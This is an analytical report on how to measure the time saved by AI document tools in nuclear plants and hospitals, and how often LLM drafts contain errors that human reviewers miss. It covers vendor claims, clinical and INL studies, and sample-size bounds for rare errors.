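FERMI models only retrieve passages, and a separate LLM can then write an answer from them. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told Oak Ridge that the company built the retrieval part first because an LLM that receives the wrong passages will hallucinate. The team also trained the models to take in longer passages, which cut the data to index by about half and doubled the system's speed. The faster search saves engineers time only if they were waiting for the search to finish.

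The utility that owns Diablo Canyon wants to cut search and retrieval time from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?* in Communications of the ACM. The utility did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Zawalick said the tools had already increased productivity in certain areas, but she gave no figure.

Even if search became instant, an engineer would still need time to read the documents. Suppose an engineer spends two hours finding the documents on a valve and three hours reading them. Instant search would cut the job from five hours to three, a saving of 40%. If the engineer also spends half an hour checking that the software found the latest version of each procedure, the saving falls to 30%.

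### An assistant for the whole industry

Atomic Canyon launched a similar tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), for the rest of the industry in August 2026. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, Atomic Canyon won a competitive selection and then developed and validated the tool with three industry bodies: EPRI, the trade association NEI and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards for American plants.

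World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants. The first uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer questions. The second searches accounts of past events at nuclear plants, so an engineer with a leaking pump could ask whether the same fault had occurred at other plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International, answers include citations that staff can check against the original records.

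Staff at several companies tested NIVA for six months before the launch. The companies included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, so the pilot was a good opportunity to time people's searches. World Nuclear News and Axios report no such measurement. A senior Constellation executive said only that the company was exploring how AI tools could help employees find and apply the industry's experience. The involvement of the three industry bodies is some evidence that NIVA meets a real need, but they helped develop it, so they are not independent judges of how well it works.

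Time saved may also be the wrong measure for the second assistant. Without it, an engineer might never have looked for a similar leak at another plant. In that case, the search adds 15 minutes to the job, which a plant that judged NIVA only by hours saved would count against it. The search may still be well worth doing if it prevents a repeat of the failure.

Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant that would suggest possible causes of equipment failures, and plans to start a pilot by the end of 2026. The plant could measure how long failed equipment stays out of service and how often the assistant's first suggested cause is right.

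Nuclearn sells a competing assistant called AtomAssist. In August 2026, the reactor developer NuScale announced that it was deploying AtomAssist, which it said could cut search times by up to 80% (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). NuScale was only then deploying the tool, so the 80% is a best-case forecast. Fox's statement that one customer halved the time it takes to prepare procedures does refer to past work, but he didn't name the customer or explain how it measured the time.

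### What "automated" means in Nuclearn's figures

CAP AI, Nuclearn's main product for condition reports, sorts the reports and sends them to the people responsible. The most specific claim about its benefits comes from *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* by SJF Ventures, one of the company's investors. SJF reports that in one case CAP AI and a second Nuclearn tool "automated 87% of over 38,000 condition reports", which saved more than 5,600 hours of engineering time, and that accuracy was 99.95%.

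SJF doesn't name the plant or the period, and the plant does not appear to have published its own figures. It is also unclear what the software did with the 87%. It may have made a decision that no person looked at, or filled in a form that someone then approved. EPRI lists the initial screening, the check for certain equipment failures, the coding of trends and the decision about whether to inform the regulator as separate tasks, so a report could count as automated even if software did only one of them and people did the rest.

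The second tool helps plants comply with the Maintenance Rule, an American regulation that requires them to identify any equipment failure that causes the loss of a safety function. Hodges and colleagues describe an earlier tool for the same task at Exelon Generation, which ran a large fleet of American reactors. That tool used older language processing and statistics rather than an LLM. Exelon trained it on about 420,000 reports and tested it on another 80,000. During 2019 the software analysed every new report while plant experts continued to review them. Exelon was satisfied with the results and automated the task, so experts no longer checked each report for this kind of failure.

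The hours in SJF's claim may come from multiplying the number of reports by a fixed time per report. Eighty-seven per cent of 38,000 reports is about 33,000, and 5,600 hours spread over them is almost exactly ten minutes each. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* estimates yearly savings this way. It starts from about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes of manual screening per report and half of the reports automated, which comes to five hours a day, or about 1,800 hours a year. SJF may have had better data, but a round ten minutes per report looks more like an assumption than a measurement.

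Multiplying the number of automated reports by the average time per report is likely to overstate the saving. Software usually takes the easy reports first, and an experienced screener may need only two minutes for a report about a broken office chair. The reports left for people are harder than average, so the time per remaining report goes up. Someone also has to check a sample of the automated decisions and correct any mistakes.

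On the other hand, the starting point of 15 minutes may be far too low. INL estimates that screening costs $1.53 million, which is about $200 per report if a reactor produces 7,500 reports a year. Fifteen minutes at $100 an hour costs $25. INL probably counts the time of more people and more steps. Until a plant records who reads each report and for how long, estimates of the potential saving from the same software could differ by a factor of eight.

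The annual saving also depends on how long the 38,000 reports took to accumulate. If one company's fleet produced them all in a single year, 5,600 hours would be nearly three full-time jobs. A plant with two reactors would need about two and a half years to produce that many, so it would save closer to one job. Either saving could justify buying the software, depending on its price, but neither would do much to reduce staffing at a site with 700 or 800 staff per reactor.

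If the 99.95% accuracy figure refers to Maintenance Rule failures, it is less impressive than it looks. Hodges and colleagues report that only 0.1% to 0.2% of condition reports describe such a failure, which would be 38 to 76 of the 38,000 reports. Software that labeled every report "no failure" would therefore be at least 99.8% accurate. At 99.95% accuracy, about 19 labels would be wrong. If all 19 were missed failures, the software would have missed between a quarter and half of the failures. The true result may be much better, but SJF would have to give the number of missed failures to show it.

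Automation could reduce delay more clearly than it reduces work. Suppose a committee meets every morning to screen 40 reports. If software sorts 35 of them immediately, those reports are handled up to a day sooner. The other five, which are likely to include the most serious or unusual problems, still wait for the meeting. The average wait would fall sharply, but the wait for the most important reports would stay the same. A plant should therefore report the delay separately for each level of severity. The delay for the most urgent problems may not fall, because workers already have to tell the shift manager about them immediately.

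### A licence chapter in one day

AI tools are also used to write documents for new reactors, where delays can hold up an entire project. The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Everstar's AI tool Gordian, which runs on Microsoft's cloud platform, had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day. The department said this typically takes a team four to six weeks.

Gordian converted an existing preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, written to meet the department's requirements, into the form that the NRC expects. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identifies the result as chapter 5 of a licence application. Gordian also listed information that an application would need but the source document lacked. Engineers had already done the safety analysis, so the one-day figure covers the conversion and not the work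 of showing that the reactor is safe.

An expert then evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department reported that the document showed "quality, rigor, and depth", but did not identify the expert or say how many errors there were. The department had not yet checked the document against NRC guidance and planned to use another AI system to do so. A scoring scheme for Gordian's performance was also still in development.

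FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC as a collaborator, but the department's announcement names only Microsoft, Everstar and two national laboratories. The announcement does not say that the NRC accepted the document.

The comparison with four to six weeks is also uneven. The department gave a typical time for a team and did not report having a team convert the same document. A team's time probably includes discussion and correction, whereas Gordian's day covers only generation. The department did not report how long the expert's review took or how long it would take to fill the gaps Gordian found. At ten minutes a page, reading 208 pages once takes about 35 hours, or most of a working week, which would still leave a large saving. Most of that saving would disappear if the expert then had to trace every number to its source and engineers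 spent three weeks on corrections.

Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at INL, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI helps his team draft regulatory and safety documents in a fraction of the usual time. He said it can get them "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but an expert still has to examine the result and is responsible for it. This is one user's impression, and 90% of the text is not necessarily 90% of the work, because the remaining tenth could include an assumption about cooling that takes a month to settle.

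The Department of Energy cites another study that found AI could cut document preparation time and the NRC's review cycles by as much as 50%. This is also an estimate of potential savings. The NRC is starting to use AI itself, but it still has to examine whatever an applicant submits, so the review could take longer if a quickly written chapter raises more questions. Some critics object that preparing these documents is safety work rather than paperwork. Finishing a chapter early may also save no time overall. If the rest of the application is waiting for test results that arrive in October, finishing chapter 5 in May instead of June does not bring the submission forward.

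## Measure the errors the model makes

Using a model to save time is only worthwhile if its drafts are accurate enough. To judge this, a hospital or plant needs to know how often the model makes mistakes, how serious they are, and how often staff make mistakes in the same task.

Researchers also need to define what counts as an error. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) sensibly defines it as a mistake that could affect a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it entered the record uncorrected, which leaves out problems of style and formatting. At the Romanian hospital surveyed, 36 of the 56 staff who used generative AI for documents at least weekly had come across such an error. Serious errors are therefore familiar to users, but the survey doesn't give an error rate because nobody counted how many documents those users had read.

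### Types of error

The table below sorts errors by their effect on the next reader. Some examples come from tests and the rest are invented. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had LLMs draft part of a safety document for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor at INL. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of a procedure that removes blood clots from the brain.

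| Error | Effect on the next reader | Hospital example | Plant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Acts on something untrue | A summary describes an artery that the report never mentioned (test of clot-removal reports) | A draft gives a gas-cooled reactor a boric acid control system, which it doesn't have (Sinha Roy and colleagues) |
| Omission | Has no reason to ask about what is missing | A discharge summary leaves out the plan to restart a blood thinner (invented) | A draft leaves out the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency (Sinha Roy and colleagues) |
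| Wrong attribution | Applies a true statement to the wrong person or thing | "My father had a stroke" becomes the patient's own stroke (invented) | A vibration reading from pump A appears under pump B (invented) |
| Lost negation or unit | Does the opposite of what is needed, or uses the wrong amount | "Do not restart aspirin" becomes "restart aspirin" (invented) | "Valve not isolated" becomes "valve isolated" (invented) |
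| Wrong category or priority | Gets the right facts too late | A message about chest pain goes into the routine queue (invented) | GPT-4 labels a safety-related report as routine (de Costa and colleagues) |
| Old error copied forward | Takes repetition as confirmation | A mistaken diabetes code from 2019 reappears in each new summary (invented) | A wrong part number from a closed job goes into the next work package (invented) |

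Each type of error requires a different check. To find a fabrication, a reviewer compares every statement in the draft with the source. To find an omission, they check the source for important facts missing from the draft, which takes much longer when the source is a week of hospital notes. An old error copied forward passes both checks because it is in the source, so someone has to ask the patient or inspect the pump to find it.

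Existing records may contain many of these old errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes et al., 2026) describes a GPT-4o tool that searched the records of 895 patients for signs that their cancer had returned or that treatment had damaged their jawbone. When the tool disagreed with the hospital's registry, experts decided which was right. Most of the mismatches were mistakes in the registry, and the tool's accuracy after this correction was about 95% to 96%. A study that assumed the registry was right would have counted these human errors as the model's.

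### Discharge summaries and handovers

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) gives one of the clearest comparisons between a model and staff. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had a version of GPT-4 write a summary for each of 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Doctors then checked these summaries and those by the patients' own doctors for errors, without knowing which ones the model had written.

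The model's summaries contained 2.91 errors on average, compared with 1.82 in the doctors' summaries. Most of the extra errors were omissions, and fabrications were about as common in both. The reviewers rated the two about equal in overall quality but found the model's summaries more concise and less comprehensive, which is consistent with the omissions.

The doctors made 1.82 errors per summary, so the alternative to an LLM isn't a perfect document. But the comparison may be slightly unfair to the doctors. A doctor can add something they remember from the ward that isn't in the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes may count it as a fabrication.

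*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week in April 2025 at a Dutch university hospital. In each pair, a doctor had written one summary and GPT-4o, built into the hospital's record system, had generated the other. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which summary was the model's. Correctness scores were similar and total quality scores were the same, but both raters would have trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries for routine use and only 85.3% of the model's. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'.

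The model's weakness was again leaving out information. Twenty of its summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and nine of those lacked the plan for managing the patient's condition.

The Dutch raters reported no fabrications, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they didn't have the full patient records. They could spot medically implausible statements, but not plausible statements that were false, such as a restart after two weeks instead of four.

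*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports a similar gap for handovers between emergency and ward doctors. Raters gave the top mark for correctness to 65% of the model's notes and 91% of the doctors'. For patient safety, the model's notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 and the doctors' averaged 4.50.

Models have done better on shorter texts. *Clinical Text Summarization*, a 2023 preprint, found that models adapted to the task fabricated information less often than human experts did. Summarising one short report is much easier than reconstructing a hospital stay from dozens of notes, so a hospital shouldn't use the error rate on one task to predict the error rate on the other.

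Stanford tested a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a working ward. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 hospital doctors used it for ten weeks, and its discharge summaries had low potential for harm. Missing details were the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The doctors gave detailed safety feedback on only 100 summaries and knew that a model had written them. The pilot is therefore good evidence that doctors can use the tool on a ward, but weaker evidence about its errors than a blinded count would be.

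### Notes from recorded consultations

An ambient scribe can introduce an error when it turns speech into text or when it turns that text into a note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied the second step. Clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences from 18 combinations of models, instructions and workflows. The fabrication rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%.

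An error rate per sentence looks much smaller than the equivalent rate per document. If a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, independently of the others, about 36% of notes will contain at least one. Fabrications probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would be affected, but some of those would contain several.

Asgari and colleagues changed the instructions and workflow and got major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. This is encouraging, but the people and the models wrote notes on different consultations, and the researchers worked at Tortus, which sells an ambient scribe.

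Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, measured errors in the first step, transcription. In May and June 2025, they used Google's NotebookLM, then running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to transcribe recordings of 12 consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. For comparison, a doctor had produced a correct transcript of each recording by listening to it at least three times.

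NotebookLM got 3.3% of the words wrong, but a consultation of about 14 minutes still had an average of 19 errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Eight of them involved medical terms, such as the drugs atorvastatin and lisinopril. Nolan and Burke listed the expected medical terms in the instruction, but this made no difference.

Most of the errors were words missing from the transcript. Omissions are particularly worrying because losing one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The software also got more of the patients' words wrong (7.2%) than the students' (1.9%), which matters because the patient's account is often the only source for the symptoms.

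About 7.3% of speaking turns were wrong, usually because the software missed a change of speaker or marked one that hadn't happened. On average, five of these errors per consultation changed the meaning. People talking over each other caused some of the errors. Better microphones reduced the number of errors but didn't eliminate them.

These figures don't measure the error rate of the final note. A model that writes a note from a faulty transcript may leave out the faulty part, guess the right word from context, or state the mistake clearly and confidently. The study tested a general-purpose product on one medical scenario, and no human scribe transcribed the same recordings for comparison.

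### Nuclear documents

Researchers have published far less about errors in nuclear documents. The INL study by Sinha Roy and colleagues is useful because it reports actual mistakes. The team used a pre-release Microsoft tool running GPT-4o to write the opening chapter of a safety analysis from design documents, and nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the chapter.

The analysts found systems in the draft that belonged to other types of reactor, including boric acid control and emergency core cooling. The draft also gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, although the test facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. GPT-4o had apparently filled gaps with facts typical of reactors in general. A reader who didn't know this design could easily miss these errors.

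Important numbers were also missing, though the model didn't cause every omission. The tool couldn't read tables or images, so it never gave the model the values in them. Other values weren't in the source documents because engineers hadn't finalised them. To fix omissions, a plant has to trace each one to the model, the search software or the source. Despite these problems, the analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about half of the writing time.

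For one section of the chapter, the team gave the same instruction to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The design document set a leak limit for the containment building of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The GPT-4o draft gave 10,500, and the two newer models gave the correct figure. If an engineer had used the GPT-4o figure as the test criterion, a building that leaked at nearly twice the permitted rate could have passed.

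| Score out of 5 | GPT-4o in Microsoft's tool | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| References to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

GPT-5.2 got full marks for factual correctness even though its draft didn't mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down. A document can be accurate and still omit the most important fact, so a plant should score correctness and completeness separately. The scores cover one section and don't include an error count, so Sonnet's perfect marks don't mean its error rate is zero. The team also had no human-written chapter in the same format to compare the drafts with.

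Error rates also depend on how an organisation sets up the tool. When Sinha Roy and colleagues let the search software include less relevant passages, the draft contained more general statements about nuclear plants that had no clear source. When they allowed only the closest matches, it lost some useful details.

Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) reported a plan for a standard test of LLMs and document retrieval in nuclear work. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the partners intend to release the test publicly, but they don't seem to have published any scores yet. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, by Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), describes a method INL has proposed for planning such evaluations.

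In 2024, Atomic Canyon reported that its search model put the correct document in the top five results about 93% of the time and in the top ten about 98% of the time. An LLM that answers from the top five results would therefore lack the correct document about one time in 14. These figures come from the company's own test and don't measure errors in the answers.

The best figure for condition reports is still de Costa and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 missed about one in ten safety-related records. They treated staff labels as correct, so their study can't show how often staff were wrong. The same model did better on a more clearly defined task. Ding and colleagues report that it gave standard names to the organs and other structures in radiotherapy plans with 96.0% to 98.5% accuracy, depending on the part of the body.

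### Results from older models

Developers have replaced nearly all the models in these studies. INL's comparison suggests that newer models make fewer factual errors, but no published study seems to have repeated the San Francisco error count with a model from 2026. Most research also takes place outside normal work. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and classified only 11% as real-world clinical use.

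A hospital or plant may still use an old model, though. In February 2026, the government cloud service that INL used had approved only models from the GPT-4 generation for producing text, although GPT-4o was by then almost two years old. At the Dutch hospital, the supplier of the record system chose the model and the researchers couldn't change it. Buyers should ask which model is in the product, and measure its errors again whenever the supplier changes it.

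### Why an average is not enough

Published fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of these summaries. Differences in tasks, models and definitions probably explain much of this range. Some researchers count the sentences that contain an error and others count the summaries that do, so their rates may not be comparable.

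Even a well-defined average counts a wrong appointment time and a wrong dose as one error each. In the San Francisco study, reviewers scored each error's potential harm from 0 to 7. The average score per error was almost identical for the model (1.35) and the doctors (1.34). Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' scored 4 or more, which meant potential for permanent harm. But the model made more errors, and reviewers rated its summaries as more harmful overall (0.84 against 0.36 for the doctors').

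This kind of analysis is rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review in which only one of 30 studies of medical summaries had analysed the risk to patients. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted an engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis to clinical text. The method ranks the ways something can go wrong, typically by how often each happens, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect. A rare error in a drug dose can then rank above a common error in a date.

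An average also doesn't show whether the same mistake recurs. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 discharge summaries a year and 1% of them contain a serious error. If 50 doctors write the summaries, the 100 errors will probably involve many drugs, tests and wards. If one model writes them all, the 100 errors could all come from reading "MS" as morphine sulphate when one ward uses it to mean magnesium sulphate. Every patient on that ward whose notes contain the abbreviation would be at risk.

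Some evidence shows that models repeat the same kinds of error. In the study of clot-removal reports, the models' fabrication rates were 23% to 25%. About 45% of the fabrications gave the wrong side for the blocked vessel, and another 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened. Given De Costa and colleagues' first instruction, GPT-4 produced about 70,000 wrong labels, nearly all of them false alarms. A screening committee would have noticed that something was wrong with its criteria long before making that many errors.

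Staff can make the same mistakes too, such as when they all learned from the same senior doctor or use the same faulty template. Researchers haven't properly compared how errors cluster among staff and in models. But hospitals usually have several doctors with different habits, and one of them may question what another wrote. When one model writes every document, this variety disappears. A second LLM that checks the first may make some of the same mistakes.

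Repeated errors are at least easier to fix than one-off errors. Once the hospital finds the "MS" problem, it can change the instruction for every future summary and search the old ones for the same mistake. This only works if someone records the errors by type, because otherwise each doctor who corrects one will treat it as an isolated slip.

### How many outputs to check

A small test can easily miss rare, serious errors. If 1 in 1,000 summaries contains such an error, someone who checks 100 summaries has only about a 10% chance of finding one. A report of a test that found no errors should therefore include an upper bound, which is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with that result.

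Let p be the true share of outputs with a serious error. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all n outputs in a random sample are clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), so the bound is the solution to

e^(−np) = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which gives np ≈ 3, or

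p ≈ 3/n

If a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year checks 100 of them and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, which would be 300 a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs to check about 3,000 summaries and find none. At 15 minutes each, that takes 750 hours.

If the checkers find a serious error, they need a larger sample to support the same claim. With one error, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the hospital needs about 4,700 outputs. With two errors it needs about 6,300.

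By these bounds, the published studies establish little about rare errors. In the San Francisco study, reviewers gave an overall harm score of 4 or more to one of the model's 100 summaries and none of the doctors'. The upper bounds are just under 5% for the model and about 3% for the doctors, so the study is too small to show which produces fewer dangerous summaries. In the Dutch study, raters found no fabrications in 292 summaries, which gives an upper bound of about 1%, assuming they would have recognised every fabrication.

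The people who check the sample will miss some errors as well. If they catch only half of the serious ones, finding none in 3,000 outputs shows only that the serious error rate is below about 1 in 500. The sample also has to resemble the documents that the tool will handle. Three thousand clean summaries from an eye department provide little evidence about intensive care, and if none of them contains "MS", they don't show how the model interprets that abbreviation.

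A random sample of condition reports can be a very inefficient way to find the most important mistakes. About one in ten of the Canadian reports was safety-related, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 300 of those. If the model labelled all 300 correctly, the plant could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 1% of safety-related reports. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the plant would need about 30,000 random reports, which a typical site with two reactors takes two years to produce.

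A quicker approach is to test the model on 3,000 past reports that experts agree were safety-related. The plant would need a separate sample of routine reports to measure false alarms. It should also keep the test reports out of the model's training data and instructions, since a model can do well on reports it has already seen and still fail on new ones.

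## Measure how many errors reviewers catch

A model's errors do harm only if they get past the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers detect and correct. If 5% of drafts contain a serious mistake, a catch rate of 80% leaves 1% of the finished documents wrong, while a catch rate of 20% leaves 4% wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it is working.

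Researchers can't measure the catch rate from ordinary work, because nobody can count the mistakes that everyone missed. So they plant known errors in documents and count how many the reviewers find.

### Drafted replies to patients

The most relevant test is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The doctors edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors were gone.

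In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word, according to epocrates. In the remaining misses, roughly a third to a half of the total, the doctor changed something else but left the mistake in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that someone checked the facts.

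The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Doctors may be more selective about drafts in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. But interruptions and a full clinic may also make doctors miss more errors. The published summaries give no review times, so it's unclear whether the doctors who caught more errors also spent longer reading.

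### When finding errors is the whole task

Reviewers seem to do much better when reviewing is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted up to seven errors in each radiology report. Two of four board-certified radiologists read each report without knowing how many errors it contained. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors in total.

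These totals suggest that the radiologists found most of the errors, although some of those they logged may not have been planted. Their job was to list mistakes, while Biro's doctors had to answer patients. The documents and errors also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the task. But the comparison suggests that a catch rate measured in a dedicated audit will be too high for everyday review.

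*RadMatch* used planted errors that were all designed to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the fabrications they logged to be insignificant. Some of Biro's doctors may likewise have noticed an error that was counted as missed and decided that it didn't matter.

Reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published catch rates for people. In one of these studies, by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone. They caught 61.8% on average, but individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%. The weakest reader missed about seven times as many as the best, so the average is a poor guide to the protection a particular patient gets.

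Even with the source document beside the summary, clinicians caught 50.4% of omissions, according to a figure that Fox and colleagues cite and regard as an optimistic upper bound. The figure comes from *CARE* (2026), which also describes a preliminary trial of software that highlights possible omissions and fabrications. All three clinicians in the trial marked more true omissions when they had the highlights, but they marked only 52.2% of the omissions that the software flagged.

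Some results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Older speech recognition often produces words that make no sense, which a reader will notice without the recording. A language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, so they may be harder to catch.

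*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical model, in which cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers say that overseeing cardiologists identified fabrications "most often", and that cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% includes only fabrications that cardiologists noticed, so it would miss any that they all believed.

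These tests all involved health professionals, so their results may not apply to a nuclear plant. Sinha Roy and colleagues had nuclear safety analysts list the errors in LLM drafts, but their lists can't give a catch rate because nobody knew in advance how many errors the drafts contained. A plant could insert errors into its own documents, such as a containment leak limit nearly twice the correct one, and count how many engineers notice them.

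### What staff report about their own checking

In a Romanian survey of hospital staff by Stoiacovici and colleagues, the 56 regular users of generative AI reported verifying an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line before putting them in the record. If errors are just as common in the remaining outputs, about 30% of errors escape this check, however skilled the reader is.

Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to skip the check, or people who check less may find fewer errors and so keep their trust. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't separate the two explanations. Users were almost as likely as non-users to worry about factual errors (73.2% against 77.1%), so knowing that a tool makes mistakes evidently doesn't guarantee a full check.

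Self-reports can't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. The 64% of users who say they have come across a clinically relevant error are describing errors they caught. The other 36% may have used the tools less, received drafts without such errors, or missed every one. Staff may also overstate their checking, since they know they are supposed to do it. Someone can read a draft line by line without opening the record it came from. Fewer than half of the staff invited returned the questionnaire, and careful staff may have been more likely to answer.

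### Why reviewers miss errors

The causes overlap, but they need different remedies, so it helps to take them one at a time.

**Automation bias**, the tendency to trust a machine's output, can be strong even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

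The correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures, so the wrong ones may not account for the whole drop. A simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. The same review reports that people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to check, so reviewers may miss more errors in summaries of long records. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more training protected doctors against automation bias, but the study had only 20 residents. Experience helps, but Dratsch's very experienced readers still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

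All of these people judged a diagnosis or a risk. *Augmentation or erosion* says that fluent text from a generative model could plausibly have a stronger effect, but that this is untested.

**Reviewers' attention can fall when errors are rare.** Suppose a doctor reviews 20 drafts a day and one in 100 contains a serious error. She meets one such error per working week. If she misses half of them, she finds one every two weeks and reads about 200 drafts in between. Nobody tells her about the errors she missed, so she has no reason to slow down.

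The experiments don't reproduce this. Biro's drafts contained errors 22% of the time and Dratsch's later suggestions 30% of the time, so the reviewers had far more reminders to stay alert than the doctor in the example. Their catch rates may overstate how many errors reviewers would catch with a tool that rarely fails.

Ambient scribes don't yet fail that rarely. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations, acted or scripted, through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The researchers work at Composo, which evaluates AI output with other AI models, and they used such models to find and confirm the failures. Two clinicians checked samples and agreed with 32 out of 33. The figure depends heavily on how strict the standard is, and it falls to 24.8% if invented patient identities and dates are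 excluded, since a patient record would have supplied them. At that lower rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would still see about five with a failure. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The doctor knows that no examination took place, so such an error gets through only if the doctor barely reads the note.

Careful review takes time that doctors may not have. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Doctors who used the scribe Nabla in the UCLA trial spent less than that on the whole note, though their consultations differed from the simulated ones and they wrote many of the notes without the scribe. If a manager has already set aside the time saved by the tool for other work, the reviewer has to read faster to free up that time.

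**Anchoring on the draft.** The first answer people see affects their own answers, even if they don't particularly trust it. Suppose a draft investigation says that the oil leak on the feedwater pump came from a worn seal. The engineer who reviews it may check which seal it was, when someone last replaced it and whether a spare is in stock, but not consider that the oil could have dripped from a pipe above the pump. An engineer who examined the leak before reading the draft would be more likely to check the pipe.

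When a statement is omitted, the reviewer has no text to question. A missing word can also be harder to notice than a replaced one, which may look odd, because the sentence often still reads normally. When Nolan and Burke had software transcribe recorded consultations, it left out an average of 51 words per consultation, replaced 22 and added nine.

The evidence that people catch fewer omissions than other errors is mixed. *For the record* reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. But the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, according to Fox and colleagues. A doctor may know from general knowledge that a reply about chest pain should mention the emergency department, but a family doctor can't work out that way that the ward planned to restart a blood thinner after two weeks.

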